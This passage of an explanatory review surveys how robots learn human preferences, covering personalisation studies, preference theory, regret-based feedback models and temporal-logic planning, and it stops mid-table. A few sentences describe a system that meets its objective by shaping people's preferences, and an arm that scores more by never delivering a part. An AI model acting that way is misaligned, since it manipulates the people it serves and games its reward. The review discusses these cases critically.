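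The researchers then asked 42 new people to rank behaviours. They used the features to estimate each person's preferences, testing five sizes of feature list for each of the three kinds of signal. Features learned from exploration gave the best estimates in 13 of the 15 comparisons, but the highest score was 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match with the person's favourite throughout the learning. For head movements, a network with random features predicted people's choices as well as the best of the learned ones. That weakens the case for using the method on an arm at a workbench, where most of what people notice is movement.

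Dennler and colleagues chose to study the signals a robot uses to communicate, partly because people's tastes in them vary widely. They note that in purely functional tasks, people tend to settle on a small set of effective behaviours. If so, placing an assembly worker in a group with similar preferences may be enough, and learning new features may matter more for how a robot communicates.

### Putting a preference into words

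A language model has already been trained on a lot of text about how people arrange tools, cupboards and kitchens, so it may need only an example or two from a new person. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which GPT-3.5 Turbo plans household jobs such as tidying a table. The person can correct the plan by saying what is wrong or by moving things. The model turns the correction into a sentence, such as "prefers objects flat on the table, not stacked", and uses it in later plans. When the model has stored as many sentences as fit in its input, it condenses them into more general ones.

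Separate software works out exact positions and checks for problems such as collisions, and the model revises the plan if something won't fit. The check matters because a person may prefer an arrangement that is impossible, such as everything lying flat on a table that is too small.

The main difficulty is that many sentences could explain the same rearrangement. If the lamp worker moves the socket to the far side of the bench, she may want sockets kept on that side, or only the part in use near her hands, or just space for her coffee. A language model will pick the explanation that sounds most usual, which helps with a typical person but misleads with others. But the worker can read the sentence and correct it in a few seconds, which she couldn't do with a value of z.

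Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 15 household activities in 22 scenes to test such systems. They supply a default preference for each type of task, and participants score a picture of the result from 0 to 10 on how well it matches that preference. These scores measure whether a robot can follow a given preference, but not whether it has correctly worked out what the participant would want at home.

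### Keeping the robot good at its job

Personalising a robot can make it worse at the task. If training rewards only what the person likes, the policy may lose the behaviour that made it work. In a simulated feeding task, Wang and colleagues started with an arm that succeeded 92% of the time for a user with balanced preferences. They gave each personalisation method 5,000 simulated comparisons.

| How the researchers personalised the arm | Success rate |
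|---|---|
| No personalisation | 92% |
| Trained a new policy, mainly on preferences | 41% |
| Retrained the existing policy on preferences | 73% |
| Kept the existing policy and adjusted its actions (PbARL) | 88% |

PbARL, the researchers' own method, leaves the original policy unchanged and adds a network that modifies its actions. Training starts from ten actions that the policy rates as suitable in a situation. One part of the training error grows as the modified actions move away from the originals. Another part grows when the policy's ranking of them differs from the ranking that the person's estimated reward would give.

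As a simplified example, suppose the original policy moves the spoon at 20 centimetres per second and a cautious user would like 10. If the network minimises (v − 20)² + 1.5·(v − 10)², where v is the speed, its output is 14 centimetres per second. The arm slows down but stays close enough to the original policy to keep what it learned about getting food to a mouth.

The protection is good but incomplete. Success fell from 92% to 88%, so the arm failed 12% of the time instead of 8%, which is 50% more often. For a simulated cautious user, success fell from 90% to 83%. Someone who depends on the arm to eat might prefer the original.

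The eight real participants said both personalised arms suited them better than the original, but only PbARL made them more satisfied overall (p < .01). The retrained arm might slow down as someone wanted and then stop with the spoon too far from their mouth. Each participant gave 200 answers, so PbARL does more to prevent the loss of skill than to reduce the number of questions.

### Stereotyping from a few actions

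A robot that places someone in a group after two or three actions is guessing from a stereotype. The guess has a better basis than age or gender because it comes from what the person does at the bench, but it can still be wrong. In the bookcase study, at least four of the 18 people didn't fit any group, and predictions for them were worse. If a newcomer does something no earlier worker did, every group gets a probability of zero, and the robot in effect picks a group at random.

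A simple improvement is to include the possibility that the new person belongs to no group. Suppose each of two groups has a prior probability of 45%, leaving 10% for "neither". At each step, she can take one of three actions. Members of a group take the action expected of that group 90% of the time and each of the others 5%, while someone in neither group is equally likely to take any of the three. After two actions that are unusual for both groups, the probability of "neither" is 83%. The robot can then stop guessing and ask, or wait until she reaches for something. Nemlekar and colleagues also suggest using the robot's confidence to decide when to ask.

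It is harder to keep the robot from reinforcing its own wrong guesses. The bookcase software treats every accepted part as evidence of the person's preferences, even if they took it only because it was there. Nemlekar and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model how the robot's actions affect the person. A robot could treat accepted parts as weaker evidence than parts the person fetched or asked for, but it would then take longer to learn.

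### Who can see the profile

A stored profile saves a worker from teaching the robot again every morning. It may also show how fast she works, when she tires and which movements she avoids. An employer could use this to assess her. If she expects that, she may change how she works around the robot, which would make its data less useful.

Grouping protects her to some extent, because the robot at the bench only has to remember which group she is in. With three groups, that reveals very little about her, but forming the groups still requires detailed records from earlier workers. If a language model describes her preferences in sentences, she can check them easily, but a manager can also read them easily. The profile could stay on a badge she carries, or the robot could delete the recordings once it has updated its estimate. These precautions are sensible, but the experiments on bookcases,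 signals and feeding didn't test them, so this objection remains largely unanswered.

### When teammates disagree

Learning each person's preferences doesn't tell a robot what to do when several people share it. For example, three workers who share an arm might disagree about whether it should take a fast, direct route or a slower, wider one. Kim and colleagues judge their policies by three measures that a designer could also use to choose a policy for a team: average satisfaction, average satisfaction among the least satisfied 30%, and the geometric mean, which falls sharply if anybody is very dissatisfied.

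| Route | Satisfaction of each worker | Average | Lowest | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and direct | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Slower and wider | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

The average favours the direct route and the other two measures favour the wide one. The mathematics makes the choice explicit but doesn't determine which measure is fair. The numbers also have to mean the same thing for each worker, and one person's 0.6 may be another's 0.9. Kim and colleagues didn't have this problem in their simulations because they wrote every user's scoring rule. They could also give different users different policies, which a team sharing one robot arm can't always do.

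Sometimes preferences only seem to conflict. The arm can keep its distance from the worker who dislikes having it close and take the direct route to the other two. But if two people are building the same cabinet and one wants to start with the doors and the other with the drawers, the robot can't satisfy both. They would have to agree on an order even without the robot, so it could ask them what they have decided.

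## What would a precise definition of preference have to settle?

If two people building a cabinet tell the robot to start with the doors, their instruction may not match what either would choose alone. Whether it counts as a preference depends on the definition, which robotics papers rarely give. They usually describe what the software estimates and call that the preference, so the word refers to several things.

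| What "preference" refers to | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in a reward function | Eight weights for assembling a pizza | Anything outside the listed features |
| A ranking of trajectories | A choice between two routes for an off-road robot | Why one is better, and by how much |
| A soft constraint | A schedule that should include the steps someone likes | How much delay it is worth to the person |
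| A parameter of a skill | How fast an arm moves while it puts on a shoe | Whether the person would accept another speed for a good reason |
| A liking reported in a questionnaire | 67% of tower builders favouring unrequested help | What they would give up for it |

Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, notes that we ask about people's preferences by asking what they would choose, what they like better, or what they think would be better. The same person can give a different answer to each question. A lamp worker might choose a fast plan because her supervisor is watching, like a quiet one better, and think a third would be better for her shoulder. If a robot asks her "Which do you prefer?", she could be answering any of the three questions.

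Hausman (2023) argues that preferences in economics are total subjective comparative evaluations, where "total" means that the person has taken into account everything that matters to them. By that standard, a worker's wish for a slower arm is only one consideration, and her preference is what she concludes after weighing it against the delay. Hausman also rejects the theory that choices alone define preferences, though several philosophers dispute his position. For a robot, the difference matters most when people act out of habit. A worker who habitually fits the switch first prefers that order if a preference is just a tendency to choose, but she may not if a preference is an evaluation.

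### Whose, over what, where, when and how strongly

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) allows the holder of a preference to be an individual or a group, so the cabinet builders' joint answer can count as a preference. But a definition should specify which. When a carer answers for a patient, or an employer for a worker, the robot shouldn't store the answer as if the patient or worker had given it.

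The definition should also specify what the options are. They could be outcomes (a finished lamp), the robot's actions (fetching the switch) or the whole collaboration (the person fits the switch while the robot fetches the socket). Someone who dislikes handling onions would give very different rankings to a pizza without onions, a robot that avoids onions and a robot that handles all the onions.

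The context and the time matter because she may want the arm further away when the workshop is crowded, or start with the socket once her shoulder gets stiff. One way to write all this down is

x ≽ᵢ,c,t y

which means that person i, in context c at time t, finds x at least as good as y, where x and y come from a stated set of options. The symbol says nothing about how strong the preference is. Strength needs more information, and different ways of measuring it can give different answers.

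### The preference relation

The relation ≽ is called *weak preference*. Logicians usually start from it because it yields the other possibilities. For any two plans x and y:

| x ≽ y | y ≽ x | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | She strictly prefers x (x ≻ y) |
| No | Yes | She strictly prefers y (y ≻ x) |
| Yes | Yes | She is indifferent (x ~ y) |
| No | No | The plans are incomparable for her |

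A preference relation ≽ is *complete* if, for any two options x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both. It is *transitive* if x ≽ y and y ≽ z always imply x ≽ z.

If the set of plans is finite and her relation is complete and transitive, some function u gives each plan a number so that x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). Economists call u a *utility function*. To build one, the robot can number the plans from worst to best, giving tied plans the same number.

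When the set of possible plans is infinite, a preference must meet a further condition for a utility function to represent it. Suppose a worker always ranks plans by the robot arm's distance from her and uses time only to break ties. This is a *lexicographic* preference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* cites Gérard Debreu's proof that no standard utility function can represent it. A robot that compares only a few dozen plans can approximate this preference well enough by giving distance a very large weight.

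Ordinal preference scores represent only the order of the options. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 represent the same ranking as 300, 2 and 1, so the sizes of the gaps between them mean nothing. A robot that has to average over uncertain results needs more than this, because the average depends on the gaps.

Choices between lotteries can supply numerical utilities. Suppose a robot arm can deliver a part in 20 seconds by a quick method that sometimes drops it, or in 30 seconds by a slow method that never does. Everyone prefers 20 seconds to 30, and 30 seconds to a dropped part. Let the utility of 20 seconds be 1 and that of a dropped part be 0. A worker who is indifferent between the two methods when the quick one drops 5% of parts gives 30 seconds a utility of 0.95. A colleague who is indifferent at 20% gives it 0.8. If the quick method actually drops 10% of parts, its expected utility is 0.9, so the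 robot should use the slow method for the first worker and the quick one for the colleague.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that this works whenever someone's preferences between lotteries are complete and transitive and also satisfy continuity and independence. Continuity ensures that a break-even probability like these exists. Independence means that mixing the same third possibility into two lotteries doesn't change which one the person prefers. The resulting utilities are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit.

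A definition of preference that includes strength has to say how to measure it. The measure could be the risk a person would take to get the option she prefers, the time she would give up for it, or, as in the noisy-choice model, how consistently she picks it. Consistency is probably the worst of these measures, because someone might pick a delivery time of 139 seconds over 140 every time without caring much about the one-second difference.

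### When she ranks neither plan higher

Completeness requires that a worker either prefer one of two plans or find them equally good, but she can do neither. Suppose she can't say whether she prefers a fast plan that takes 140 seconds or a quiet one that takes longer. The robot then finds a way to do the fast plan in 138 seconds. She prefers this to the original fast plan, but still can't rank it against the quiet one. If she had found the original two plans equally good, she would now prefer the 138-second plan to the quiet one.

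If she had been indifferent between the original fast plan and the quiet one, the improvement should have tipped the balance:

faster ≻ fast and fast ~ quiet, so faster ≻ quiet.

Suppose a woman working with a robot has no preference between its quiet plan and its fast plan. The robot then offers a faster plan, which she prefers to the fast one, but she still has no preference between it and the quiet plan. She wasn't indifferent between the first two plans, because if she had been, she would now prefer the faster plan to the quiet one. No single score can represent her preferences either, because the quiet plan would need the same score as both the fast plan and the faster one, and those two scores have to differ.

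This *small-improvement argument* depends on transitivity, which people can violate when differences are tiny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but anyone can taste it between the first and the last. If two seconds is too little for her to notice, her answer may only show that she can't judge such small differences. The argument is more convincing if she clearly cares about the two seconds when she compares the fast plans with each other.

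She may also not have thought about it. Trying each plan for a day might then settle the matter, though the answer could change from one week to the next. In some cases, there may be nothing to settle because the advantages are too different to weigh against each other. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls such cases *preferential gaps* and cites experiments that found incomplete preferences in people.

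Ordinary comparisons are a poor way to detect a gap. Under the noisy-choice model, a robot expects an indifferent person to pick each plan half the time, and someone who can't compare the plans may do the same. If every 15 seconds saved is worth 1 unit of reward and β is 1, making one plan two seconds faster should raise the indifferent person's chance of picking it only from 50% to 53%. The robot would need roughly 900 independent answers to detect that shift. Letting the person answer "I can't compare these" would be much quicker, though she might mean that she hadn't seen the difference.

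The distinction affects what the robot should do. If she is indifferent, it can pick either plan for a reason as small as saving one second. If the plans are incomparable, she may care a great deal about which one she gets, so the robot should leave the choice to her, or at least keep both plans open.

A robot doesn't always need a complete ranking. Hansson argues in *Decision theoretic foundations for axioms of rational preference* that preferences can guide a single decision under much weaker conditions than completeness and transitivity. If a person prefers one of five plans to all the rest, the order of the other four doesn't matter unless the favourite becomes impossible, perhaps because a part is missing.

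### Preferences that go round in circles

Strict preferences can also violate transitivity. Suppose a worker who ignores small differences prefers plan A to B because A is clearly faster, B to C because B is clearly quieter, and C to A because C keeps the bench clearer. A robot that always switches to the plan she prefers to the current one will keep switching and deliver nothing.

The *money pump* is the best-known argument that rational preferences must be transitive. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a stamp collector with circular preferences pays a dealer 10 cents for each of a series of swaps and ends up with the stamp she started with. The argument assumes that she will accept every swap no matter how much she has already paid, but most people would presumably notice after a round or two that they were losing money.

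Researchers disagree about what software should do with such answers. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) presents a preference model that can represent cycles, for use with language models, and reports better results than the Bradley-Terry model. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues for imposing widely accepted axioms in advance, because a system that reproduces someone's inconsistencies imitates their oversights instead of supporting their interests. A robot that has to pick one plan can treat the cycle as a warning, but can't use it to choose. Forcing the answers into a ranking would let the robot choose, but risks inventing a preference she doesn't have. If there is time, the robot could show her all three plans together.

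### Two models built for robots

Robotics researchers have also tried to define preferences before deciding how to learn them. *A Taxonomy of Preferences for Physically Assistive Robots*, by Canal, Alenyà and Torras, does this for robots that feed or dress people. It mainly divides preferences into *decision-making* preferences, which help the robot choose its next action, and *configuration* preferences, which set how it performs that action. Whether to warn someone before putting on a shoe is a decision-making preference, and how hard to push is a configuration preference.

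Preferences can be global or specific to a task, and a specific one overrides a global one. A *modifier* limits when a preference applies. In the researchers' example, a fictional 80-year-old recovering from a broken right arm likes the robot to move at medium speed in general, but to feed her slowly in the morning. She can keep her foot raised for 30 seconds when alone, and for a minute when a relative is helping.

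This lets a robot represent context and manner, which a bare ranking of plans leaves out. Carers can contribute because the entries are in everyday language. But the entries don't record how strong a preference is, so the robot can't work out how much slower a meal should be to make it more comfortable. The precedence rules also don't specify what the robot should do if two modifiers apply at once and call for different speeds.

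Canal and colleagues count impairments as preferences, so someone who can't move her right arm "prefers" not to use it. This is convenient for a planner that avoids the arm either way. But a person might use an arm she would rather rest if she had a good enough reason, while she can't use an arm she is unable to move, whatever the reason. A robot that stores both as preferences loses that distinction. Canal and colleagues don't count safety as a preference, because they think users shouldn't be able to adjust it.

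*We'll give you what you want* (Abdel-Keream, Bessler and colleagues, 2023) focuses on what a person's options are. When a robot asks "coffee or tea?", the person chooses between a future in which they drink coffee and one in which they drink tea, rather than between two liquids, because neither drink exists yet. The paper's model is an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary of concepts and relations that software can reason with. It defines an option as a description of a hypothetical situation, which can include people, objects, actions and times, and a preference as a disposition to tend towards some options when making a decision.

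A robot can therefore represent a conditional preference, such as that of a person who wants their spouse to cook on workdays but likes to do the cooking on other days. The descriptions also have to hold everything else equal. Otherwise, the robot might infer that someone who prefers coffee would rather drink coffee in agony than tea in comfort.

The model orders the descriptions with a *partial order*, which allows two options to be incomparable. The query for someone's favourite selects options that no other option beats, so it should return both of two incomparable breakfasts. Taken strictly, a partial order can't rank two different options as equally good, because if each is at least as good as the other, it treats them as the same option. It also rules out cycles, although Abdel-Keream and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences can contain them. Like the taxonomy, it doesn't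 measure how strong a preference is.

The researchers checked the model with example queries, which took about a millisecond each, so software can retrieve preferences in this form quickly. The robot has to know the preferences already, and the researchers leave learning them to future work.

### Do people judge the result or the decision?

A definition also affects what a robot learns from the same answers. Most software treats a person's choice between two short clips as a comparison of the reward collected during each clip, or *partial return*. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose that people instead compare *regret*, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best the robot could have done.

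Suppose an arm is 5 seconds from the worker and loses 1 point per second until it delivers the part. In one two-second clip it moves towards her, and in the other it moves away. Both clips collect −2 points, so partial return predicts that she will pick each half the time. Regret also considers where the arm starts and finishes. When moves have certain results, it is

regret = V(start) − [reward in the clip + V(end)]

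where V is the most reward the arm can still collect from a given position. Moving towards her leaves the arm 3 seconds away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Moving away leaves it 7 seconds away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that she will pick the first clip 98% of the time, which seems much more realistic.

Assuming that people choose by partial return can cause a robot to learn the wrong job. Adding 2 points per second to the reward changes both totals by the same amount when the clips are equally long, so it doesn't change the predicted choices. But an arm that gains a point per second until it delivers the part can score more by never delivering it. Knox and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, choices based on regret always identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, while choices based on partial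 return sometimes don't.

The lottery problem comes up here too. In one example, a safe action earns nothing, while a risky one has an even chance of losing 10 points or winning 11. Someone who always picks the clip with more reward ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing. They would give the same ranking if the prize were 9 points, although the risky action would then lose points on average. Someone who judges by regret prefers the risky action when the prize is 11 points and the safe one when it is 9, whatever the outcome.

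To see which model describes people better, the researchers recruited people online and taught them a game in which a delivery van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Moves cost a little money, reaching the destination earns 50 dollars and hitting a sheep loses 50. People then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. After removing those who misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

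The average prediction error (log loss) was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. This is roughly equivalent to giving people's actual answers probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50%. Regret did better than partial return, but neither model predicted individual answers well.

The effect on learning was clearer. With training sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, the software reached near-optimal play more often when it assumed regret than when it assumed partial return. With about 180 or more, both versions always reached it. The researchers had also chosen some of the pairs to help the partial-return version, which did worse than random play without them. The assumption seems to matter most when preferences are scarce, as they would be at a workbench.

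Regret also has a weakness, because it relies on people recognising good behaviour when they see it. A new worker may not know that the arm could have taken a better route. The participants had learned what everything in the game was worth, so the experiment tested how people express a goal they have been given, not what they personally want.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers what happens when people judge by regret but the software assumes partial return. The software then learns how much worse each action is than the best one, and treats that as the reward. If nothing at the bench changes, the arm may still behave sensibly. But if moving left was best only because the worker stood on the left, the arm may keep avoiding the right after she moves there.

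### Teaching people to fit the definition

The designer can try to make people's answers fit the model instead of making the model fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with similar grid games in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training a system on people's judgements. The table shows whether each method moved people's answers towards the intended model, compared with a control group.

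| What the researchers did | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each path's partial return or regret | 39–43 | Yes (p < .01) | Yes (p < .01) |
| Trained people to work it out | 10 | Yes (p < .01) | Yes (p < .01) |
| Trained people in one game, then asked about another | 10 | Yes (p < .01) | No |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Slightly (p < .05) | No significant effect |

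Displaying the numbers isn't practical with a real robot, because calculating them requires the reward that the software is meant to learn. Training people to calculate regret is practical but tiring, and the researchers suspect that those who learned it were too worn out to apply it in a new game.

Changing the question takes almost no effort. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" But new wording can have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random events, one question was meant to make people consider expected results, but it significantly shifted their answers towards regret instead.

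Training people to use a particular definition of preference didn't always improve what the software learned. People trained to use partial return did use it, but their answers produced a worse reward function than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the weaknesses of partial return itself. Their conclusion that all the training improved the learned rewards contradicts this result.

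They suggest that designers could collect answers under both models, since each captures something the other misses. Partial return captures that winning a lottery is better than losing, and regret captures that buying the ticket was a bad idea. A robot could ask the person at the bench whether she liked how a delivery turned out and, separately, whether she would want it done that way again.

### Does the robot discover preferences or help create them?

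Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats the person's preferences, θ, as a fixed fact that she knows and the robot doesn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people instead construct preferences from their reasons and values. They propose modelling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options on each thing she cares about, tries to weigh these evaluations against each other, and then decides. She may fail to weigh them, which leaves a preferential gap.

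If they are right, the worker may have stable views about noise and speed but no settled view about how many seconds of delay a quieter arm is worth. She works that out when the robot asks, and her answer may be different on a tiring Friday. A robot that averages her answers would have a figure for that trade-off that she never held on any day.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The wording experiments show that answers depend on the question, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say the wording changed how people expressed their preferences, not the underlying reward. That is a fair description when people have just learned the rewards of a game, but it is less clear that a worker has an equally definite reward function behind her answers.

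The robot can also change what people want. In the cross-training experiment, eight of 36 people had changed their preference by the end of training. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system judged only by whether it satisfies people's expressed preferences could succeed by shaping those preferences. For example, suppose an arm always brings the socket first, and 30% of workers want that. After a month, 80% want it because they have got used to it. The arm now satisfies more workers without having learned anything about their preferences.

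Comparing what the arm does with what people wanted at the start would expose this, but that standard is imperfect too. Some people may never have tried starting with the socket, and may have good reasons for changing their minds. A fairer test would have everyone work both ways for a week before choosing. Half would start with each order, so that the researchers could see whether people just favour the one they used last.

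Preferences can still be useful to a robot even if people construct them only when asked. If a worker constructs an answer now and acts on it for the next ten minutes, the robot can fetch the right parts during that time. Problems arise when the robot stores the answer and applies it months later, or to a different job.

### Are preferences the right thing to aim for?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that AI systems shouldn't treat preferences as their target at all. They criticise four assumptions: that people roughly maximise a utility function, that rational agents should do so, that a system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a system serving many should satisfy their combined preferences. They object that serving even one person this way treats their preferences as unchanging, complete and independent of context and other people. They want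 each system to follow standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and they want the people affected to negotiate and agree on those standards.

A good human assistant at a workbench hands over a screwdriver handle first, even to someone who has never expressed a view about it. Nor would the assistant help a colleague rush a job in a way that injures her shoulder just because she prefers to finish early. A robot guided only by her comparisons might hand her the screwdriver point first and help her rush the job.

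*Position* (2026) also argues against using combined preferences as the target, on the grounds that even coherent preferences often make societies dysfunctional. It favours standards that people endorse on reflection, such as being competent instead of merely reassuring. It addresses society as a whole, so it has little bearing on which part a robot arm should fetch next.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give robotics the best reply to their own criticism by accepting that learning a reward function can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against each other. Assembling a lamp is a very narrow shared task. They also acknowledge that reward functions are useful because they are compact, while a long list of individual comparisons would give little guidance in a new situation.

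Standards of good assistance also leave a lot undecided, such as whether the switch or the socket should come first, and a good assistant would find out which the worker wanted. The two approaches are compatible if standards limit what the robot may do and preferences guide its choice among the remaining options. Canal and colleagues already do this by keeping safety outside the user's control.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up the critique, objecting that current methods for training language models treat preferences as fixed and the same for everyone. Robots that group people or gradually forget old evidence already avoid part of this problem. But they still usually assume that each person has a complete ranking at any given moment. A robot that learns a single score cannot represent a worker who has no ranking between the fast plan and the quiet one.

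## What can a robot do with a formal specification that a learned score does not allow?

A *formal specification* states what someone wants precisely enough that a planner can use it and software can check behaviour against it. Besides leaving some plans unranked, it can keep the task goal separate from the person's preferences. Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints*, object that a single score mixes what the robot must do with what the person would merely like.

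Suppose a finished lamp adds 100 points and each second subtracts 0.1, as before. The software has also learned a penalty of 30 points for each time the arm comes within half a metre of the worker. Each of the four deliveries for a lamp brings the arm that close once, so the penalties total 120 points. A lamp that takes 140 seconds therefore scores 100 − 14 − 120 = −34. Standing still for 140 seconds scores −14, so the robot delivers nothing. The designer could raise the value of a finished lamp to 10,000 points, but a neural network that has learned the whole reward from comparisons may not contain a separate number for the goal.

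Narcomey and colleagues make the goal a hard constraint, so the planner considers only plans that reach it. Preferences are soft constraints, which a plan should meet if it can. With the lamp, the planner would compare only plans that finish it, so a penalty for coming close could not make it choose a plan in which the robot stands still. This works only if the designer knows the goal. Narcomey and colleagues think designers often do, because the requirements of a job tend to be fixed while preferences vary from person to person.

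### Learning soft constraints from ten answers

Narcomey and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that sets a table. The simulated users could have preferences about whether the robot left cupboards and other containers open or closed, how many containers it operated, and the order in which it did parts of the job. Each user answered ten questions by choosing between two ways of setting the table. A neural network then predicted all three preferences.

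A person's single answer often fits more than one preference. Suppose the robot closes the cupboards and serves snacks before dishes in one option, and does neither in the other. Someone who picks the first option may care about the cupboards, the snacks or both. The researchers therefore trained some networks to predict how likely each preference was, instead of picking one as correct.

The table shows how often one of these networks, trained on slightly noisy answers, got all three preferences right. It also gives the results for a simple rule that picks at random from the preferences that fit all ten answers.

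| How reliably the simulated users chose | Network | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 68% | 90% |
| β = 10 | 65% | 53% |
| β = 1 | 22% | 7% |
| β = 0.5 | 17% | 6% |

The simple rule does best with perfect answers, but one wrong answer can eliminate the correct preferences. The network handles mistakes better, and no other version beat it on noisy answers. But at β = 1, which the researchers describe as a typical level of noise, the network was right less than a quarter of the time. Separating the goal from the preferences limits the harm from unreliable answers, because a robot that gets someone's preferences wrong still sets the table, though it may leave a cupboard open.

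Soft constraints can also conflict. If all the cupboards start open, a robot can't both close them and operate as few as possible. The planner needs the relative importance of the two preferences, which Narcomey and colleagues assume to be equal. The designer would still need something like Gombolay and colleagues' weighting of preferences in seconds to settle such conflicts.

### Rules about order and time

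Many preferences concern when things happen, and *temporal logic* can state them precisely. Most of this work uses linear temporal logic on finite traces, which describes runs that end. It combines ordinary "and", "or" and "not" with a few words about time.

| Term | Example from the lamp job |
|---|---|
| Eventually | The shade is on at some point |
| Always | The arm is at least 30 centimetres from her face at every step |
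| Until | The socket stays off until the switch is on |
| Next | The arm is back at the shelf one step from now |

Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024) use this logic for preferences in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*. In their example, a small flying robot pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids in Bob's garden. Its battery lasts 12 steps, it can't pollinate in the rain, and it has to hide whenever a bird enters the same part of the garden. The tulips have the shortest lives, so Bob's favourite outcome is for the robot to pollinate them first and then at least one other type ("tulips first"). The worst outcome is for it to pollinate only daisies, only orchids or nothing ("little done").

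Two outcomes lie in between. The robot might pollinate two types, starting with daisies or orchids ("others first"), or only tulips. Bob considers these outcomes incomparable, which is different from considering them equally good.

With t, d and o for pollinating tulips, daisies and orchids, the formula for Bob's favourite is

(¬d ∧ ¬o) U (t ∧ ○◇(d ∨ o))

where ¬ means "not", ∧ "and", ∨ "or", U "until", ○ "next" and ◇ "eventually". In words, the robot pollinates no daisies or orchids until it pollinates tulips, and at some later step it pollinates daisies or orchids.

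### From formulas to a plan

The planner must track the robot's progress on these formulas at each step. It can do this with an *automaton*, a set of states with rules for moving between them. The automaton for the garden needs six states.

| What the robot has pollinated so far | Outcome if it stops there |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Little done |
| Only daisies | Little done |
| Only orchids | Little done |
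| Only tulips | Only tulips |
| Two types, starting with daisies or orchids | Others first |
| Tulips, then another type | Tulips first |

An ordinary automaton only sorts runs into those that satisfy a formula and those that don't. Rahmani and colleagues replace this division with a graph of the person's preferences between outcomes, and call the result a *preference automaton*. In their earlier paper, *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (2022), the user had to supply the automaton. The newer software builds it by making a separate automaton for each formula, running them in parallel, and labeling each combination of states with the most preferred of the formulas it satisfies.

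This procedure follows the formulas exactly, which may surprise the person who wrote them. If someone states only that they prefer visiting A to visiting B, the software treats a run that visits both as no better than one that visits only A, because A is the most preferred result in each run. Someone who prefers visiting both has to add a formula for that preference.

To plan, the software adds the automaton's state to its description of the situation, because the robot's position, the battery and the weather don't record which flowers the robot pollinated first. In the garden, this increased the number of states from 10,460 to 36,649. Building both models took about five seconds.

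### Ranking policies when goals are incomparable

Because of the rain and the bird, each policy gives Bob a probability of each outcome. If he had a score for each outcome, the robot could compare the policies' average scores. With only a partial ranking, it can compare how likely each policy is to reach a given outcome or a better one.

Suppose outcome a is best, d is worst, and b and c are incomparable. Three policies have these probabilities:

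| Policy | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Only a is better than b, so the chance of "b or better" is the chance of a or b. The same method gives the chance of "c or better".

| Policy | a | b or better | c or better | d or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
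| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1 |

Policy 1 beats policy 2 because its probability of reaching a given outcome or better is never lower and is sometimes higher. Policies 1 and 3 can't be ranked, since policy 1 is more likely to reach b or better and policy 3 is more likely to reach c or better. Researchers call this comparison the *weak stochastic order*.

Rahmani and colleagues also use two other stochastic orders. The *weak\** order compares policies by their chance of avoiding each outcome and everything worse. For example, avoiding d means getting a, b or c. The *strong* order compares policies on every set of outcomes that includes everything better than its members, so it makes all the comparisons of the other two. All three orders give the same results for policies 1, 2 and 3.

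The weak and weak\* orders can also disagree. In an example from the paper, one policy gives b, c and d with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Another gives a, b and d with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The two are equally likely to reach b or better. The weak order ranks the second policy higher because only that policy can reach the best outcome, a. The weak\* order ranks the first higher because it avoids the worst outcome, d, 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the second. The strong order ranks neither above the other.

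Choosing between the weak and weak\* orders therefore means choosing an attitude to risk. A designer who picks one without asking Bob adds a preference that Bob never expressed. The strong order avoids this but leaves more policies unranked.

### Choosing among the policies that remain

The planner searches for policies that no other policy beats. There are usually too many to compute, so Rahmani and colleagues sampled 1,000 for each order by giving the planner random weights for its objectives. These are three of the results for the weak order.

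| Tulips first | Others first | Only tulips | Little done |
|---|---|---|---|
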